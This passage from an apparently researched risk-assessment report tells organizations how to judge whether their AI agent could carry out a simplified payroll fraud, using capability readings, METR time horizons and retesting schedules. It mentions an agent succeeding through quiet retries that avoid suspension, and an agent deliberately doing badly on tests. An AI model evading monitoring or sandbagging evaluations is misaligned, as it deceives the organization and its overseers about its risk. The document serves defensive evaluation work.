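| The skill that most limits the agent | 60% success | The chance of finishing the simplified fraud rises to about half |
| Suspensions after harmless failed attempts | 3 or fewer in 20 | With quiet retries, an agent that succeeds on 13% of tries has about an even chance of eventual success |
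| Published 50% horizon | The top of the 95% interval reaches the job's length for a newcomer | The measurement no longer rules out an even chance |
| Longest tasks in a published suite | The agent completes half of them | Too few failures remain to show what the agent can't do |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 5 points above the model last tested | The 80% horizon has probably doubled |
| Pace of progress at a leading developer | Twice the earlier rate | Test results go out of date in half the time |

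The assessor should give the most weight to the first three readings because they come from the organization's own agent, systems and staff. The others take less work to monitor, and the assessor can use them to decide when to repeat those three tests. If the organization can't repeat them promptly, it should assume that the agent has reached the human standard for that job. A low score on any test gives little reassurance if the agent may have had a reason to do badly.

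Some of these readings have already passed their thresholds. METR's range for Anthropic includes a doubling of pace, and by May Time Horizon 1.1 could no longer set a reliable upper limit for the best agents. The interval for Opus 4.6 reached 66 hours, so the limit can't be relied on for any technical job that a newcomer could finish in less time. The payroll fraud would take a newcomer 200 hours or more, so on this reading it was still out of reach in February.

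The index can be used to estimate how quickly a test result goes out of date. The best models gain 14 to 16 points a year, or five points in about four months, which corresponds to a doubling of their horizons. An organization that tests its agent once a year could therefore be relying on a result from when horizons were an eighth as long. Testing every quarter would limit the growth in horizons between tests to about 70%. A change of model or harness should also prompt a new test, even if the next one isn't due.
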